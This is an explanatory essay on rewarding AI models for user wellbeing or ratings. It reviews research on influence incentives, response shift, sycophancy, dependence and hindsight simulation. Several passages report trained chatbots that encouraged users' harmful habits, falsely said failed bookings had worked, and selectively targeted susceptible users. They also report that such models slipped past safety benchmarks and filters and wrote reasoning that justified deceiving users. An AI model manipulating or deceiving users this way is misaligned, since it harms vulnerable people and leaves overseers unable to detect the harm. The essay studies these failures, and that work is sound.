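|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step on, the best strategy is to convert Bob against his initial wishes. Changing him lowers the system's reward once and raises it at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average evaluation can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

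Carroll and colleagues answer the objection that the numbers are rigged, and that natural Bob would rate conversion far below −100 if it were really so bad. They point out that the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in return, and the two would go on doing this forever. The example proves only that the incentive can exist. Finding out whether trained models act on it requires experiments.

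A daily mood rating such as StayWell's resembles Bob's step-by-step evaluations. A PHQ-9 total two weeks later is closer to another setup that Carroll and colleagues consider, in which the person's final self judges everything. In that setup the system needs one exposure instead of three steps, because the converted Bob looks back and rates that exposure 100, whereas he would have given 10 for being left alone. Subtracting a baseline score does not help much, because the earlier Ruth rated only her own two weeks and nobody asks her what she thinks of the person she later becomes.

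### Eight objectives and their failures

If the final self is the wrong judge, a developer could choose another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, using Bob and several other invented people. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate being a poet.

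| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours converting Bob from the third step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favours converting Bob at once |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds people to views they would outgrow, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people develop further |
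| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Favours clickbait, and handles slow tasks badly |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

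The initial-reward objective is attractive for wellbeing because it judges the assistant by the user's starting preferences, so the assistant gains nothing by changing them. But Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on those of a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

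ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most careful of the eight. It allows influence only where no possible version of the person would be worse off, by that version's own standards, than if the system did not exist. Among the strategies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other improves on for every version. Natural Bob and converted Bob disagree completely, so the system must leave Bob alone. An assistant for depressed people would often be in the same position, because hopelessness can make a person reject things that would help.

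These toy examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't rule out an objective that works tolerably in most real conversations. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved the theoretical problems.

### Therapists change standards too

Good therapists often deliberately change the standards by which patients judge their lives. A perfectionist who rates her life at 4 because she never became a surgeon may leave therapy with the same job and a rating of 7, and few people would call that a measurement error. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, point out that response shift can be a benefit of treatment, since cognitive behavioural therapy aims to change how patients think. They re-analysed four trials involving people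 with insomnia, cancer survivors and people with diabetes, and found signs of response shift in every treatment group and some control groups. Correcting for it made only a marginal difference to the results.

That is reassuring about therapy as clinicians practise it, where nobody selects the techniques for their effect on f, but it doesn't settle which changes of outlook are good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad of afterwards. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Yet most people would be far happier to see Diana nudged than Bob converted.

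Philosophers have raised the same concern about adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction understates what they lack. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who seemed to feel no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Rewarding an assistant for users' life satisfaction would give it an incentive to avoid such encouragement, because becoming angry about their condition could lower users' scores.

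Sen and Nussbaum concluded that one must also look at what people are able to do and be. But adaptation isn't always a loss. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, cite evidence that life satisfaction almost fully recovers within two years of a moderate disability, and it would be perverse to wish otherwise. They ask whether a court should then award lower damages to accident victims who adapt well. We can't use satisfaction ratings to decide that, because the question is how much the ratings should count.

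Several tests might distinguish the perfectionist from the fox, and each works in some cases. One is whether the person asked for the change. Somebody who sees a therapist about perfectionism has agreed in advance to a new standard. Approval given only afterward is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have produced it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content.

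Another test is whether the new belief is true. A therapist who persuades a patient that her colleagues don't all despise her is usually correcting a false belief, but the remark about sisters who barely speak may create one. This test is less useful for Carla, because no fact settles how much a career should matter. Elster's distinction suggests asking whether she knows how her view changed, and whether she would keep it knowing that. One could also ask whether she would take an interesting job if offered one. If she would, her indifference to work probably had more to do with her prospects than with her values.

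Users' behaviour offers a check on their reported scores. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a forum post, argues that if people begin to use a happiness scale differently, their answers should become worse at predicting major life decisions. A developer could look at whether users who report a 7 leave their jobs or partners about as often as people who reported a 7 before the assistant existed. This might catch a user whose score has risen but who is as bored as ever, though it would miss someone so resigned to their situation that they no longer consider leaving.

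A therapist can apply most of these tests by talking to the patient, but a reward model receives only the conversation and the change in score.

### Happiness as an official target

Parties other than the assistant might also act on the reporting function. The economists Frey and Stutzer expected that if governments made national happiness the goal of policy, officials would manipulate the figure, as they already do with others. Governments have reduced official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limit for joining the single currency. Officials who can't manipulate one indicator can switch to a more flattering one, since happiness research offers many. A company that trains on wellbeing scores would have similar choices about which questionnaire to use, when to show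 it and which users to include.

Frey and Stutzer also worried that citizens would "play the system" once they knew that their answers influenced policy. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, go further and conclude that a national happiness index can no longer be trusted once it becomes a policy goal. That seems too strong for an assistant with millions of users, because one person's answers would barely affect the training, so few people would bother to lie. Users have more reason to answer dishonestly when their answers affect them personally, for example if they expect a low score to bring a worried phone call or a high one to end their access to a service they like. They would have that reason whatever the assistant does.

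## Do models learn to exploit the people who score them?

The example of Bob doesn't show whether training would lead a model to act on an influence incentive, since training can only reward replies the model happens to produce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings can turn a well-behaved assistant into a manipulative one. They trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of replies that were bad for them.

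### Training on simulated thumbs

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad examples. They then used KTO, a training algorithm that doesn't need examples in pairs, to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They generated new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

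| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to drinking, gambling, theft or another harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | A risky choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
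| Politics | A user asks a slanted political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the original model had behaved well in nearly every setting, and new behaviour emerges under KTO only through random variation in the replies. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit wanted reassurance about taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as borrowing. Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest tested, with 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful after the same training.

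### Two users in a hundred

Few people who seek help with their drinking would give a high rating to a chatbot that told them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, while the others preferred good advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

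To see why, suppose an independent user rates good advice 8 and encouragement 1, while a susceptible user rates good advice 5 and encouragement 10.

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 1.18 |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2%, good advice for the rest | 8.04 |

Singling out the susceptible users raises the average rating by only 0.1 points, but it raises the rating of each conversation with one of them by 5 points. Training works on individual conversations, and these contain words that the others don't, so the model can learn to reply to them differently.

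The model can also learn to target susceptible users from details unrelated to any weakness. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible people. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the model had only the later conversation to tell the groups apart and was less accurate. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

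Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. The test questions don't come from users with the relevant background, so they rarely trigger the harmful replies. An average can also hide harm, even when it includes the affected users. If a new version left 2% of users much more depressed and the rest slightly less so, the average PHQ-9 total could still improve.

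### Safeguards and caring reasons

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training did little to improve the therapy model's behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did raise the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

Williams and colleagues had more success using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the blatant material, yet the model could still learn to be harmful from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

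The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, hidden from the user, before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes while proposing to deceive the user for their own good. The training had never rewarded written reasoning, so it hadn't directly taught the model these excuses. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it isn't firm evidence of intent. Still, a developer can't check a wellbeing-trained assistant just by looking for concern about wellbeing in its reasoning.

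### What a simulation can prove

The harmful preferences in these experiments came from the researchers' instructions to the simulated users, so it is unsurprising that a model rewarded for encouraging gamblers learned to encourage them. The more informative results are that safety training failed so quickly, that the harm was so selective, and that the usual tests did not detect it.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. Their booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting people who take the risky option reliably enjoy it. They reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would, and that a small minority of users with bad judgement is enough for it to emerge. This is a good answer for the therapy setting, where they tested a small minority of such users, but a weaker one for the other settings, where every simulated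 user could be exploited.

The models were also much smaller than today's leading assistants, and more capable models might resist this training better. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused instructions to argue for conspiracy theories. But this doesn't show that it would withstand training, which changes the weights that produce the refusal. A more capable model might also be better at recognising which users are susceptible.

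The experiments provide the least evidence about long interactions, since most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond its level in the shorter runs. They expect better algorithms to change this but haven't demonstrated it.

### From simulated users to real ones

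A later study, also with simulated users, supports part of the result. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a similar Llama model on satisfaction ratings from therapy conversations. They varied the share of "biased" users, who had unhealthy ideas and liked replies that agreed with them. On a general test of deception, the model's deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users and about 31% with 10%. The increase appeared even though the test was unrelated to therapy. But it was small, and both training methods gave a slightly lower rate at 20% biased users than at 10%.

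The closest evidence from real users is Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes scored replies low for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead. Real feedback can therefore discourage safe behaviour, as assumed in the simulations. Han and colleagues compared reactions across types of conversation, which would not reveal a harmful reply that only 2% of users receive.

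Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those evaluators were strangers, so the models had far less personal information to use in persuading them than an assistant has when a user has told it about their marriage and their drinking.

Real people can also be poor judges of advice that works against them. In *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people talk to an AI adviser about a financial or emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Participants rated four ways of handling the problem before and after the conversation. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a bad option, such as avoidance or self-blame. An earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making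 is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), reports harmful shifts in about 42% of emotional decisions made with these advisers, compared with 13% made with a neutral one.

In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% of participants called the basic misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser. The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers followed instructions instead of learning from ratings. But if training did produce such an adviser, the developer would get little warning from users' thumbs-up ratings.

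### How far can an assistant move someone?

A model can exploit its influence on people only if it has some, and the evidence of that influence varies greatly with the circumstances. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. In text conversations about a British policy, typically lasting 14 minutes, the models moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for debaters and 7 for canvassers. People who talked to the AI also gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had an unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised donations by 7p.

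The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

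| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

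This is reassuring about politics but less so about wellbeing. Economic policy may come up only occasionally over eight weeks, whereas someone like Ruth opens the app to talk about her sister and her sleep. She is paying attention and has asked for advice, so her situation is more like the open conversation. The covert chatbot also had to argue against what people already believed. An assistant that raises a wellbeing score by telling Ruth her quarrel is normal would meet little resistance.

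Covert influence can be strong when someone has a decision to make. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People chose sponsored titles nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them as when a traditional search engine did. But political opinions and book choices are quite different from depression symptoms, and none of these experiments measured whether a conversation can change someone's PHQ-9 answers.

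### When the score comes two weeks later

Training on a symptom scale would discourage much of the behaviour Williams and colleagues observed. Users reward bad replies partly because they can't yet see the consequences and don't know what the chatbot has done behind the scenes. A delay helps with both, since by the end of the fortnight the traveller may have found out that the booking failed, and the pharmacist may have lost her job. The PHQ-9 questions are also about sleep, appetite and hopelessness rather than the assistant, so a user who enjoyed being agreed with won't necessarily report fewer symptoms.

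Some influence would last long enough to affect the scores. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, longer than the two weeks a PHQ-9 covers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But those people had talked to the AI about the issue only briefly, while Ruth can talk to her assistant every day, including the morning she fills in the form.

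Even a very weak influence on users could affect training if the developer has enough of them. When two equal groups are compared, a difference of 0.034 standard deviations is twice its standard error once each group has about 7,000 people. A popular assistant has far more users than that. The effect on any one person would be too small to notice, but a reward model trained on everyone's scores could still learn which replies tend to produce it.

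Targeting could also survive the delay. A reward model that predicts how far each user's total will fall can use whatever users have said about themselves, and some people's answers are easier to shift than others'. For example, one user likes to please, and another judges her life against whoever she last heard about. The assistant could learn to offer the second user a reassuring comparison that most people never see, and a detail as irrelevant as a favourite colour might trigger it. Noisy fortnightly scores would slow the learning of this pattern, but they would also slow the learning of good advice.

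## Can a better mood now hide harm later?

A reward's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences. If a reply helps at first and does harm later, a reward with a short horizon counts only the help. A two-week horizon is long enough for a traveller to discover a failed booking, but too short to show whether someone should have left a marriage.

### One relationship, three survey dates

Suppose a user, Helen, is in a failing relationship. Every night she asks the assistant whether things will be all right, and it tells her that all couples go through distant spells. She feels better, goes to sleep and puts off talking to her partner another day. A more candid assistant would point out that she has been asking the same question for weeks and help her plan the talk. She would feel worse that evening, and worse for the next couple of months because the talk would end in a separation.

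Helen rates her life at 4 out of 10 when she starts. The reward is her later rating minus that 4.

| Time of survey | Nightly reassurance | Frank replies |
|---|---|---|
| Same evening | 6, reward +2 | 3, reward −1 |
| Two weeks later | 4, reward 0 | 3, reward −1 |
| Six months later | 3, reward −1 | 7, reward +3 |

These numbers are made up, but the pattern requires only that reassurance wears off by the next day and that a separation hurts before it helps. The wrong replies still score higher on the two-week survey, which matches the period the PHQ-9 covers.

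A nightly survey would also hide Helen's decline. If the reward is the change in her rating over one conversation, raising it from 3 to 5 in the sixth month earns the same +2 as raising it from 4 to 6 in the first. Even the six-month survey's result depends on when she takes it. If the form appeared just after a reassuring chat, she would answer 5 and the reward would be +1.

The assistant hears only Helen's side and can't know that the relationship is failing. If the relationship were sound and Helen were just anxious, the frank replies might damage it. A developer could find out which replies work better on average only by following up with users later.

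### Advice that people like too much

People tend to give high ratings to advice that may harm them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. In each experiment, half the participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour and half got replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were on a 7-point scale after endorsing replies than after disapproving ones.

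| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author (human or AI) | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the endorsing chatbot with similar questions. Yet when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, only 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Existing assistants already tend to endorse users. Across 11 models, the average model sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online posts where the community had blamed the writer.

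The experiments have no neutral condition, so disapproval may have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions and their opinions of the chatbot, rather than their mood, and did so straight after the exchange. The results therefore show that people prefer advice that makes them less willing to apologise, but not how their relationships turned out.

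Ratings from real users show the same pattern and give some evidence of what happens later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. It flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations did on average.

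When the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings fell well below average for distorted judgements and actions. Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote said things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. If such a user never finds out, a survey six months later won't detect the harm either.

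This evidence is only suggestive. The signs of harm often included expressions of regret, so low ratings in that category are partly a result of how it was defined. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so a reward that combines several aims may not inherit the full bias of raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

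The best evidence on wellbeing scores themselves comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including short versions of the PHQ and GAD, into one wellbeing score. They measured it before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

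Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Their average wellbeing score was 0.09 lower than the control group's on the day and 0.02 lower at the follow-up, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies.

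A same-day reward based on these results would teach an assistant to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies, but a reward at two or three weeks would give it no reason to prefer either topic. The trial found no lasting harm from the advice. Everyone in it talked to the chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested a single session with a filter that removed harmful replies, which is very different from Helen's nightly habit.

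### Teachers with good ratings

Universities have faced a similar problem for decades, because they judge teachers partly by what students say at the end of a course. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam, and teachers divide the marking by question, so a lenient teacher can't raise their own students' grades. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on calculus, whether or not they liked the first one.

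Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course received better ratings, but on average their students did worse in the later courses. The calculus teacher who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for grades in the introductory course. Carrell and West point out that teachers saw the exam in advance and could spend class time on whatever would raise scores. Students of less experienced teachers without doctorates did better in the introductory course and worse in the later ones.

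*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found something similar at Bocconi University in Italy, where students were also randomly assigned to teachers. Students of the best and worst teachers differed by about 43% of a standard deviation in their grades in later courses, and the more effective teachers tended to get lower ratings.

Some findings are less stark. In an earlier version of their study that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a milder claim than that higher ratings predict lower achievement. At Bocconi, the negative relationship between ratings and teaching effectiveness was weaker in classes with more high-skill students. Ratings also carry some information about students' later choices. Carrell and West cite work by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos in which ratings affected whether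 students dropped a course or took more of the subject.

The comparison with wellbeing is imperfect because the universities could check the ratings against a later exam, whereas a developer who surveys Helen in six months is still relying on her opinion.

### Why not just ask later?

If early ratings mislead, the developer could ignore how Helen feels tonight and use only her rating after six months. But the longer wait makes the credit-assignment problem worse. In six months Helen has about 180 conversations with the assistant, with perhaps 900 replies, and the developer has only one rating from which to work out which replies helped or harmed her.

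Comparing two versions of the assistant is quite manageable. The developer assigns users to the old or new version at random and compares average ratings at the end. The number of users needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference between the versions in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If d is 0.05, a third of the average benefit from showing clinicians their patients' scores, then n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,300. Knowing where each user started reduces this. If first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7, about 3,200 users per group are enough.

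Such a trial would be easy to run on a popular assistant, but it would show only which version was better, without identifying the better replies. If the 0.05 standard deviations were the sum of equal contributions from 180 conversations, each would contribute 0.00028. Detecting an effect 180 times smaller requires 180² times as many users, so detecting the effect of one conversation would take 6,300 × 180², or about 200 million users in each group.

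Pooling similar replies makes this far easier. The developer could have the assistant choose at random each night whether to reassure Helen or be frank with her, do the same for everyone like her, and check whether users who happened to get more frank nights ended up happier. Under the same assumptions, that would take about 2.3 million users in total, all with a similar problem and all using the assistant every night. But the harm in Helen's case comes from steady reassurance that lets her keep postponing a decision. The experiment could miss that harm, because an assistant that is reassuring on some nights and frank on others might never cause it.

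Time is a further cost. Twenty rounds of training with a six-month wait in each would take ten years.

### Predicted and simulated futures

A developer can avoid waiting for long-term wellbeing ratings by predicting them from early data. It might follow some users for six months, train a model to predict their final ratings from data on their first two weeks, and use the model's predictions for everyone else as the assistant's training reward.

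The Air Force Academy example shows how this could fail. Good students presumably do well in both introductory and advanced courses, so a model trained on their records would learn that high early grades predict high later ones. If the academy then rewarded teachers for predicted later grades, it would favour those who raised early grades and harmed later ones. Similarly, users who feel better after two weeks may mostly be people whose lives are going well. The model would learn that an early lift in mood predicts later wellbeing, and training on its predictions would teach the assistant to produce that lift through reassurance.

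A safer predictor would learn from past trials of different versions of the assistant, and count an early sign only if versions that improved it also improved ratings six months later. That requires many long trials. The choice of early sign also matters. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring clarity, regret and progress towards the user's goals. Whether Helen has talked to her partner probably predicts her next six months better than her mood tonight does. But once such talks were rewarded, the assistant would have a reason to push everyone into them, including couples who don't need them.

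Another approach is to simulate the future and show it to the rater. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight simulation. They trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. The assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution, because customers gave higher ratings when they expected to be happy with the product. In the hindsight version, the customer gave the rating after a language model had simulated the purchase and whether the product met the customer's needs.

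The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 real people, who made choices in an imaginary shop.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings taken before the outcome would not have distinguished the two assistants. The method works because an assistant can raise a customer's hopes but can't change what the simulator shows. Liang and colleagues argue that it works even when the simulator makes mistakes, since the assistant gains nothing by distorting its forecasts.

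A table of features can show whether a television has 8K resolution, but the simulator would have to guess how the next six months of Helen's relationship will go. If it were too hopeful about struggling couples, training would still favour reassurance. Liang and colleagues tested only choices whose results a customer could learn within minutes, and they acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

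### More time to change the user

A longer horizon also increases the reward from some kinds of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, converting Bob to conspiracy theories produced a net gain only from the third step. Helen's standards could change in a similar way. Suppose frank replies lead her to give a rating of 7 half the time and 3 otherwise, for an average of 5 and a gain of 1 point. If the assistant instead spent six months persuading her that most long relationships feel like hers, she might reliably answer 6, a gain of 2, even though nothing at home had improved.

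A same-evening reward would give the assistant little reason to attempt this, because a discouraging talk about other people's marriages might lower that evening's rating. Hindsight simulation doesn't solve the problem either. It rests on a mathematical assumption that the user's preferences are fixed, so it protects against false expectations but not changed standards. Six months is also long enough for Helen to start relying on the nightly chat. And some honest news will never improve her mood, however long the developer waits.

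## Could an assistant score well by making people depend on it?

Dependence is reliance on the assistant that leaves a person less able to cope without it than if they had never used it. Without that comparison, the definition would also cover many harmless kinds of reliance.

### Glasses, insulin, sleeping pills and friends

People can depend on something without being worse off for having used it. A short-sighted woman who loses her glasses can't drive home, but she sees about as well as she would if she had never worn them. Someone with type 1 diabetes will die if they stop taking insulin, but they would have died much sooner if they had never had any.

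Some sleeping pills cause dependence. They can lose their effect with nightly use, and people who stop taking them may sleep worse for a while than they did before they started. For someone who keeps taking them, part of each night's benefit is then relief from a problem that the earlier pills caused.

People may be sad to lose an assistant whether or not it has made them less able to manage alone, so a test for dependence has to measure what they can do without it. A man whose best friend dies, for example, may be more miserable than if the two had never met, yet few people would say the friendship harmed him. Though grieving, he can still make decisions and confide in other people, and the friendship may have made him better at both. He would be much less able to manage alone if the friend had decided everything for him and discouraged him from seeing anyone else.

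### Omar's three ratings

Suppose a user named Omar gets anxious before difficult conversations at work. He usually calls his brother first, or goes in nervous and finds that it goes all right. He rates his life at 5 out of 10. Then he starts asking the assistant to calm him down and tell him what to say, and six months later his rating is 6. When a billing problem locks him out for a month, his rating falls to 3. He has lost the habit of calming himself down, and he and his brother rarely talk any more.

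Suppose also that similar people who never used the assistant stayed at 5 throughout.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omar before and after | 6 − 5 | +1 |
| Omar with and without the assistant | 6 − 3 | +3 |
| Omar without it, against people who never used it | 3 − 5 | −2 |

The before-and-after comparison is right about how Omar feels while he has the assistant, but it contains no information about how he would manage alone. Taking the assistant away provides that information, and the subtraction then counts it in the assistant's favour:

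6 − 3 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 3)

Only 1 of the 3 points is an improvement on his old life. The other 2 are harm, because he now scores lower without the assistant than he did before he started using it. If six months with the assistant had weakened him further, so that he scored 1 without it, the same test would show a benefit of 5 points.

The loss appears only when we compare Omar's rating without the assistant to the ratings of people who never used it. His starting rating is a poor substitute for theirs, because people often look for help at a low point and many would have recovered anyway. If the people who never used it had risen to 7 in those six months, Omar would be 1 point behind them with the assistant and 4 points behind without it.

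To measure dependence, a developer could offer the assistant to a random half of a group, withdraw it after six months and then compare the two halves. The developer could also measure coping directly, for instance by recording how Omar handles a difficult conversation on a day when he can't consult the assistant. Either measurement should wait until users have had some time to adjust, since losing any familiar tool is disruptive at first.

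Whether Omar is worse off overall depends on how often he has access. If he has it for a share a of the time, his average rating is

6a + 3(1 − a) = 3 + 3a

which is above 5 whenever a is more than two-thirds. Most apps work far more often than that, so he may have made a good bargain. But he would now pay to avoid a 3-point fall, for a product that improved his life by 1 point, and the company can raise the price or replace the model whenever it likes.

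### Wanting it more, liking it less

Most trials of chatbots have measured how attached people feel rather than how well they cope alone. The most careful of these is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and to one topic, either their emotional lives or British politics. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

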